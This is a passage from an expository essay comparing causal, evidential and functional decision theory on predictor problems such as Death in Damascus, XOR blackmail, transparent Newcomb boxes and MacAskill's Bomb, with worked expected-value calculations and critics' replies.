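With these numbers, the threshold is one half.

| Probability of Rule K | Daily risk if you stay | Daily risk if you flee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.25 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 13,333 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.75 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 6,667 |

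Fleeing increases your risk of dying by b if Death follows Rule K and reduces it by a − b if he follows Rule L. The safer your refuge, the more confident you need to be that Death follows Rule K before you should stay. If a hospital reduced b to 1/100,000, you should flee unless k was above 0.9. If Aleppo was at least as dangerous as Damascus, you should never flee there.

Hearing the warning doesn't help you work out which rule Death follows, because he warns the same people under both. Under either rule, someone who stays hears a warning one day in 10,000, and someone who flees hears it one day in 20,000.

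The people he doesn't warn are more informative. If Death applies the same rule to everyone, then a single person's death without a warning rules out Rule L. Finding no such deaths counts in favour of Rule L, but only if you look at people who would have fled. Suppose you begin with k = 0.6, so you plan to stay. You then examine records covering 10,000 days in the lives of people who flee when warned, and find that none of them died unwarned. Under Rule K, the chance of this is about 0.37. By Bayes' law, k falls to

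(0.6 × 0.37) / (0.6 × 0.37 + 0.4) ≈ 0.36,

so you should now plan to flee. A follower of UDT can use this evidence too, as she can with Dai's urn.

### Advice for someone already warned

Suppose that Death is standing in front of you and you are certain that you will die tomorrow. The policy theorist still tells you to choose based on Death's announcement rule. Under Rule K, you should stay in Damascus, even though Death will be waiting for you there if you do. If you were someone who flees, you wouldn't have heard this warning today, but you might have died in Aleppo long ago.

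You could object that this advice doesn't help you. Reducing your daily risk was worthwhile when you had days ahead, but now you have one left. Under Rule L, the policy theorist wants you to spend it in a hospital that you know won't save you, while an evidential theorist would tell you to go home to your family.

The objection resembles the case for keeping the $100 after Omega's coin lands tails. Suppose again that your life is worth $1,000 and fleeing costs $1. Under Rule L, the policy of staying costs you an average of 1,000/10,000 = 10 cents a day, while the policy of fleeing costs 1,001/20,000, or about 5 cents. So before any warning, you would choose the policy of fleeing. Once Death has warned you, though, fleeing costs you a dollar and gains you nothing.

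The policy theorist replies that the objection is only about the day you hear the warning, but how you respond to warnings also affects how often you get them. Under Rule L, people who would go home get warnings twice as often as people who would hide. If the objection would persuade you to go home, Death can foresee this, and he warns you more often.

This reply has an advantage over the argument for paying Omega, because being someone who hides makes you less likely to face Death's warning at all. But even if the reply is right, hiding won't save anyone who has already heard the warning. If you think you should act only for the sake of what can still happen, you will go home instead of hiding.

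The simulation argument for paying Omega applies here too, on the same assumptions. Under either rule, Death has to check every day what you would do if he warned you, but if you would stay, he actually warns you only about once in 10,000 days. If he checks by simulating you hearing the warning, there are about 10,000 simulated warnings for every real one. When you hear the warning, you are almost certainly in a simulation, so even an updating agent has a causal reason to stay under Rule K and to flee under Rule L.

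## When is it right to act against a message you believe?

Someone who hides after Death's warning believes that hiding won't save her. She hides because Death, if he follows Rule L, gives fewer warnings to people who hide. Other messages put you in a similar position. You believe what you have read or seen, and it seems to show that one option is better, but the best policy is to take the other. How convincing the policy is depends on what it can change in each case.

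### A letter about termites

You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, and you think there is a 1 per cent chance that it is true. If it is, the damage will cost you $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether you have termites and predicts whether you would pay her $1,000 on reading a certain letter from her. She sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true: you have no termites and will pay, or you have termites and won't pay. You have just received the letter, which explains this rule.

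Yudkowsky and Soares call the case XOR blackmail, where "XOR" means "exactly one of the two" in logic. In *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects that this isn't what people normally mean by blackmail, because the predictor didn't put the termites there and paying her won't get rid of them. The case simplifies an earlier one by Soares and Fallenstein, in which an honest researcher uses this kind of message to get $100 million from an artificial agent that has grown rich on the stock market.

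An evidential theorist pays. Given that she has the letter, paying would mean she has no termites and loses only $1,000, while refusing would mean she has them and loses $1,000,000.

A causal theorist refuses to pay. Let p be her probability of termites after reading the letter. Paying can't affect the termites, so her expected cost is 1,000,000p + 1,000 if she pays and 1,000,000p if she refuses.

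A follower of FDT also refuses, but she decides by asking what would happen if her decision procedure responded to the letter with "pay" or with "refuse". The predictor would have foreseen either response, so the response determines in which cases the letter comes.

| Response to the letter | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter, lose $1,000,000 | Letter, lose $1,000 | $10,990 |
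| Refuse | Letter, lose $1,000,000 | No letter, lose nothing | $10,000 |

People who pay and people who refuse have termites equally often. People who pay get the letter only when they have no termites, while people who refuse get it only when they do. If t is the probability of termites, paying costs an extra $1,000 × (1 − t) on average, so refusing is better unless termites are certain.

In *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Soares discusses the case with an anonymous correspondent. The correspondent agreed that refusing is the best strategy beforehand, but thought that paying is best once you know you will receive a letter. Soares replied that paying wastes $1,000 whatever you have learned. The disagreement is over whether to count what your act indicates about the termites or only what it affects.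 It isn't over whether to update, as it is with Omega's request, because a causal theorist who has updated on the letter would agree with Soares.

Defenders of EDT usually answer the Smoking Lesion by saying that a smoker can notice her own urge to smoke, and that once she has, smoking gives her no further evidence about whether she has the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this answer doesn't help with the letter. Even someone who knows exactly how she reasons, and is nearly sure she will pay, would regard refusing as terrible news, because the letter links her payment to the termites.

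### Paying for better news

David Lewis accused EDT of recommending that people manage the news like an ostrich. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) think XOR blackmail supports the accusation. They also offer a case that needs no outside predictor. John's captors secretly toss a fair coin and will free him if it lands heads or torture him if it lands tails. Before they do either, they put him through two rounds with a coloured light. The light is green 90 per cent of the time if the coin landed heads, and red 90 per cent of the time if it landed tails. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure the light is red in any later round. His captors then erase his memory of the round. He is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red.

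John sees a red light. If he is someone who doesn't pay, the chance that he will be tortured is 90 per cent. If he does pay, the chance is still 90 per cent when the light is red in both rounds, but 50 per cent when it was green in the first round and red in the second. He can't tell which round he is in, so his probability of torture is somewhere between 50 and 90 per cent. An evidential theorist who cares enough about torture therefore pays, even though the dollar only makes the light less informative. Followers of CDT and FDT keep the dollar.

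The result depends on how John should update when he doesn't know which round he is in, a question as controversial as the Sleeping Beauty problem. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that on one view of such cases, paying doesn't lower his probability of torture, so someone who holds that view could follow EDT and refuse to pay. In XOR blackmail, a follower of EDT has to pay whichever view they hold, but unlike John's case, it requires an outside predictor.

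### A belief about a cosmic ray

In XOR blackmail, an evidential theorist pays because of a connection that someone else has set up. Soares also describes a case in which the theorist's belief about herself is enough to create the connection. The theorist can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit her brain and make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, in which case she will need a hospital check-up costing $1,000. She believes that she takes the $100 only if a ray has hit her.

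An evidential theorist who holds this belief calculates that taking the $100 would mean she had been hit, leaving her with 100 − 1,000 = −$900. So she takes the $1, which makes her belief true. On the rare occasions when she takes the $100, a ray really has hit her, and she loses $900.

A causal theorist reasons that her choice doesn't affect cosmic rays. If h is the chance that one has hit her, taking the $100 is worth 100 − 1,000h and taking the $1 is worth 1 − 1,000h. So she takes the $100, and the belief turns out to be false. A follower of FDT does the same, because whether a ray hits her doesn't depend on what her decision procedure produces.

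For the evidential theorist, the belief is self-fulfilling, and the opposite belief would be too. If she believed that she took the $1 only when a ray had hit her, she would expect taking it to leave her with $1 − $1,000 = −$999. She would therefore take the $100, and this belief would also be true. Her initial belief about herself thus determines whether she gets $1 or $100. Soares concludes that you can control such an agent by telling it suitable facts about itself.

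A defender of EDT could ask how anyone would come to believe this. Most people have a long record of preferring larger sums, and they would need strong evidence to believe that they take $100 only when something has gone wrong in their brains. That makes the case unlikely, but it doesn't improve the evidential theorist's reasoning once she has the belief. Her belief about her behaviour is also accurate, so she can't object that she has been misinformed, as she can in the Smoking Lesion.

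### When the large box is empty

In another case of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the small box contains $1,000 and you see that the large one is empty. If you leave the $1,000 behind, you will go home with nothing. A causal theorist takes the $1,000 because her choice can't put a million in the large box. An evidential theorist also takes it, because she already knows the million isn't there.

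How a follower of FDT acts depends on exactly which behaviour the predictor is trying to predict. Suppose its predictions of that behaviour are right 99 per cent of the time.

| The predictor fills the large box if she expects you to | With an empty large box, the best policy is to | Average payoff of the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| leave the $1,000 when you see the million | take the $1,000 | $990,010 |
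| leave the $1,000 when you see the empty box | leave the $1,000 | $990,990 |
| leave the $1,000 whichever you see | leave the $1,000 | $990,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares use the rule in the top row, as do MacDermott and colleagues. Under that rule, the predictor's forecast doesn't depend on what you would do with an empty box. If you find the box empty even though you would have left the $1,000 on seeing the million, the predictor has made one of her rare mistakes about you, and you may as well take the $1,000. All three theories therefore agree that you should take it.

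In the middle row, the predictor predicts whether you would leave the $1,000 if you saw that the other box was empty. Of the people who would leave it, 99 in 100 see a full box and can take both boxes, for $1,001,000. The other one sees an empty box and gets nothing. Someone who would take the $1,000 sees a full box only one time in a hundred, so her average payoff is $11,000. A follower of FDT therefore leaves the $1,000 when the other box is empty, even though she can see that she will get nothing.

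Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* doesn't specify what you would see when the predictor considers your choice. Schwarz treats the full box and the empty one as interchangeable, and says a follower of FDT would take only the large box in either case. This is true in the bottom row of the table but false under Yudkowsky and Soares's own rule. His objection to how they talk about what would happen is better. If you are looking at an ordinary empty box, the natural answer to "What would you get if you took only that box?" is "An empty box." He suggests they instead ask what would be true if FDT recommended taking only that box, and admit that this is a different question.

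### A bomb in the left box

MacAskill's main example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* resembles the middle row of that table, with your life at stake. You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free but contains a bomb that will slowly burn you to death if you take it. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of you to see which box you would choose. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and nothing there if she predicted Left. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases. She left you a note saying that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

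Followers of CDT and EDT pay $100 to take Right. Taking Left wouldn't cause the bomb to disappear. It also wouldn't be evidence that there is no bomb, only that the predictor made a mistake.

A follower of FDT takes Left. She reasons that if her decision procedure responds to the note by choosing Left, then it responded in the same way in the simulation, and the predictor would almost certainly have put no bomb there. Let L be the number of dollars that burning to death is as bad as losing. Before the prediction, the two policies have these average costs:

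take Left on seeing the note: 10⁻²⁴ × L

take Right on seeing the note: almost exactly $100.

Left is the cheaper policy unless L is more than 10²⁶, a hundred trillion trillion dollars. If 10²⁴ people who would take Left each met such a predictor, you could expect one to burn to death and the rest to save $100 each. People accept a much greater risk of burning to death when they drive across town to save a few dollars, even though they might say that no amount of money makes up for such a death.

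A reader of MacAskill's post noticed that it doesn't say what the simulated person sees. If the simulated person sees no bomb, she will take Left, because it is free. The predictor will then predict Left, and you will see a bomb only if the prediction has gone wrong. What you do when you see the bomb doesn't affect the prediction, so even an updateless agent should take Right. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) specifies that the prediction is about what you would do if you saw the bomb, and the calculation above depends on this assumption.

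The simulation argument might settle how to respond to Omega's request, but it doesn't settle this case. If the simulated person sees the same note as the real one, you can't be sure you aren't the simulated one. If you expect to take Right, both of them see the note, so you have about an even chance of being the real person, and Left is far too dangerous. If you are sure you would take Left, the real person almost never sees the note, so you are almost certainly in the simulation, where taking Left saves the real person $100. A causal theorist who cares about the real person could therefore settle on either box, depending on which she expects to take.

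### Making bad outcomes inconsistent

Soares defends FDT with a general claim about what decisions are for. When someone writes a program that lists its possible actions, works out what would follow from each, and outputs the one with the best result, they make it contradictory for the program to output a worse action. Soares thinks that all decision-making power comes from this ability to create contradictions, and that we run a decision theory on a machine to make bad futures impossible, or at least very unlikely.

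With an accurate predictor, you have this power even over situations you never enter. Before writing to you, the termite predictor has to consider what you would do if you received her letter and had no termites. If you would refuse to pay, the letter would be false, so an honest predictor can't send it in that case. As Soares points out, you never actually get to create the contradiction, because your readiness to do so keeps the letter from being sent when you have no termites.

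This sounds paradoxical if you apply it to the situation you are in, because that situation is real and nothing real is contradictory. It makes better sense as a claim about how you are disposed to respond. Suppose a predictor cooks you dinner and chooses only from dishes she expects you to eat. If you would refuse liver, she never serves it, so your disposition to refuse it affects what she might serve even though you never have to send it back.

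The ability to rule things out doesn't tell you what to rule out. Soares lists four combinations in the termite case, according to whether you have termites and whether you get a letter. Your response to the letter determines which two of the four are possible:

- If you refuse, the letter comes with termites, and no letter comes without them.
- If you pay, the letter comes without termites, and no letter comes with them.

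An evidential theorist can therefore say that she, too, is making a bad outcome inconsistent. By paying, she ensures that she never has both a letter and termites. But she has termites just as often, and when she does, she gets no letter. To see that ruling out that combination isn't worth $1,000, you have to add up the costs over all four combinations, weighted by probability, as the calculation for policies does.

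Soares accepts that an agent who reasons this way doesn't update on the letter. She acts as if she might still be in a world that the predictor is only considering. This is harmless in the termite case, because refusing also saves her $1,000 if the letter is real. The same reasoning is dangerous in MacAskill's example. Being someone who takes Left makes the bomb very unlikely but not impossible. If she sees it anyway, her policy has already failed to prevent it, and taking Left will kill her unless she is in a world that the predictor is only considering.

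### Does the person with the note suffer for nothing?

MacAskill argues that taking Left violates his Guaranteed Payoffs principle, because you know what is in each box. He finds the recommendation to take Left much less plausible than the worst recommendations of CDT and EDT. The 2026 critique *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* agrees and adds another example. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor who is 99.9 per cent accurate wakes only those she expects to painfully cut off a leg thirty years later, for no further benefit. You have now been awake for thirty years. The critique argues that it would be absurd to cut off your leg to make it likelier that you woke up, since you already know that you did.

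If waking up is worth W to you and keeping your leg is worth C, the policy of cutting it off is worth 0.999 × (W − C) and the policy of keeping it is worth 0.001 × W. Cutting it off is the better policy if W is more than about 1.001 × C. The example has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, except that you lose a leg instead of $1,000 and there is no driver you might owe anything to. Many people who would pay the driver out of gratitude would keep the leg.

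Schwarz makes a similar objection. His blackmailer, like the one in the 2026 critique, threatens people she expects to pay. She demands only $1, is very occasionally wrong, and is the last person who will ever blackmail you. Schwarz says that you should refuse according to FDT, but that you are already being blackmailed, and "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

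Demski replied to MacAskill that Bomb describes a decision as seen by someone who has already seen the bomb. But the description also includes the predictor's error rate, which implies that things usually turn out differently, so Demski thinks we may insist on counting those other outcomes. If we judge agents by the whole process that puts them in front of the boxes, as he does in Omega's game, those who take Left do extremely well. MacAskill can again answer that he is asking about the act, not the disposition.

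You could also compare the person holding the note to a gambler who made an excellent bet and lost. Losing doesn't make the bet irrational. But the gambler has no choice left once the dice have landed, while someone who sees the bomb can still pay $100 and live. She therefore needs a reason to go through with the loss as well as a reason to have made the bet.

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) bases that reason on the link between you and the predictor. If you correctly predict that a calculator will show 76 for 34 + 42, your prediction and its display depend on the same function, addition. In the same way, if the predictor works out what your decision procedure produces, the forecast and your choice both depend on that procedure, and you shouldn't imagine changing one without the other. This is a good argument when the forecast was right, but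 the person who takes Left and burns is the one case in 10²⁴ in which the forecast and the choice differed, and she has read a note that says so.

Another defence is that you may not be the real person. One contributor to LessWrong argued that in Schwarz's blackmail case, your decision determines whether you are real. If you pay, you almost certainly are, and if you refuse, you are probably someone the blackmailer only imagined. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. He saw no argument for treating this as relevant to rational choice.

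A reader of Schwarz's post tested FDT with much smaller sums, in an example that Schwarz then tidied up. On Monday, Alice pays Fred $20. On Friday, she asks for $9 back and convinces him that she had decided how much to pay by working out what FDT would recommend if she later made this request. If it had recommended keeping the $9, she would have paid him $10. It recommended returning the money, which amused her, so she paid him $20. According to FDT, Fred should return the $9, because $11 is more than $10. To follow this advice, he has to compare keeping $11 with a payment of $10 that he knows he didn't receive. This is the transparent-box problem without a million dollars or a bomb to sway anyone's judgement.

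Schwarz also tests FDT on the decision to have a child. You know that having a child would make you miserable, but you have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you probably wouldn't exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all. Schwarz concludes that FDT recommends having a child, and that its followers live much worse lives in this case than followers of CDT. A reader objected that your father can't have faced the same choice, because his existence didn't depend on it as yours does. Schwarz answered that you need only have reason to believe he did. It is hard to establish what FDT recommends here, because nobody has specified how to work out what would follow if it had recommended something else.

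These exchanges leave the two sides about where they stood over Omega's $100. In Bomb, someone who would take Left almost certainly keeps $100 and never sees a bomb. But once you have seen one, that benefit exists only in what might have happened, so the critics are right that taking Left now does nothing for you. Defenders of taking Left have to say that a sacrifice can be rational even so, which is much harder to accept in Bomb than when you lose only $100.

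### When the predictor can be wrong

One reader of Schwarz's post objected in 2019 that nearly all his cases against FDT were impossible. A blackmailer who predicts perfectly never threatens someone who would refuse, so nobody refuses her and faces ruin. Schwarz replied he had always meant the predictors to be fallible. MacAskill's case also needs a predictor who can make mistakes, because otherwise nobody who would take Left could find a bomb there.

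But if the predictor is fallible, the best policy depends on how often she is wrong. Another reader pointed out in 2022 that FDT doesn't always tell you to refuse a blackmailer who demands $1. Suppose that ruin would cost you $100,000, and that the blackmailer threatens people she expects to pay. She is wrong about each kind of person with probability e. The policies cost

pay: 1 × (1 − e)

refuse: 100,000 × e.

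Refusing is cheaper only if the blackmailer's error rate, e, is below about 1 in 100,000. If she is 99 per cent accurate, refusing costs $1,000 on average and paying costs 99 cents, so a follower of FDT pays. If she demands $99,000 instead of $1, refusing is cheaper as long as she is right more than about 50.3 per cent of the time. Schwarz agreed that FDT may recommend paying, but noted that a reliable enough blackmailer still gives him the example he wanted.

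Bomb changes in the same way. Suppose that burning to death is as bad for you as losing $10 million.

| Chance that the predictor is wrong | Average cost of taking Left | Average cost of taking Right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10²⁴ | far less than a cent | $100 |
| 1 in 10 million | $1 | $100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $99.90 |

So a follower of FDT takes Right if the predictor is wrong more than about once in 100,000 cases. MacAskill's example depends on her being far more accurate than that, and on your being sure that she is. Suppose you initially thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that she was a sadist who puts a bomb in Left whatever she predicts. The policy of taking Left then has an expected cost of about L/1,000,000, so Right is better if L is more than $100 million. If you would take Left and you see a bomb, she is also far more likely to be a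 sadist than to have made a mistake that happens once in 10²⁴ cases. Someone who really found such a note would have good reason to pay the $100, even if they followed the policy that is best under a sensible prior.

The predictor's accuracy matters less in XOR blackmail. Suppose she sends the letter whenever it would be true if her forecast of your response were right, and her forecasts are only 99 per cent accurate. On average, people who refuse still lose $10,000, because they pay her nothing, while people who pay lose $10,980.20. Refusing remains the better policy however inaccurate she is, because paying never gets rid of termites.

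An evidential theorist still pays when the predictor is 99 per cent accurate. By Bayes' law, paying lowers her probability of termites to about 1 in 10,000, while refusing raises it to one half. She values paying at about −$1,102 and refusing at −$500,000. She stops paying only if the predictor's accuracy falls below about 51.3 per cent, because the letter is then such weak evidence about termites that the better news from paying is not worth $1,000 to her.

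### What your policy controls

These cases can look alike because a predictor responds to your policy in all of them. They differ in what that response changes and in what you give up by keeping to the best policy once you have the message.

| Case | What you learn | What your policy controls | What keeping to the best policy costs you then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging | The coin fell tails | The payoff in a case you do not see: $10,000 on heads | $100 |
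| XOR blackmail | You have a letter about termites | Who receives the message, but not the harm: letters go to people with termites or to people without | Nothing, and you save $1,000 |
| Transparent boxes | The large box is empty | The harm itself: whether the million is missing | $1,000 if the predictor considered what you would do with an empty box, and otherwise nothing |
| Bomb | There is a bomb in Left | The harm itself: whether the predictor plants a bomb | Your life, to save $100 |

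XOR blackmail is the only one of the four cases where the best policy never requires you to give anything up, so a causal theorist can follow it without abandoning her theory. The cosmic ray case has no row in the table because it involves no predictor. In that case, how you choose determines only whether what you believe about yourself is true.
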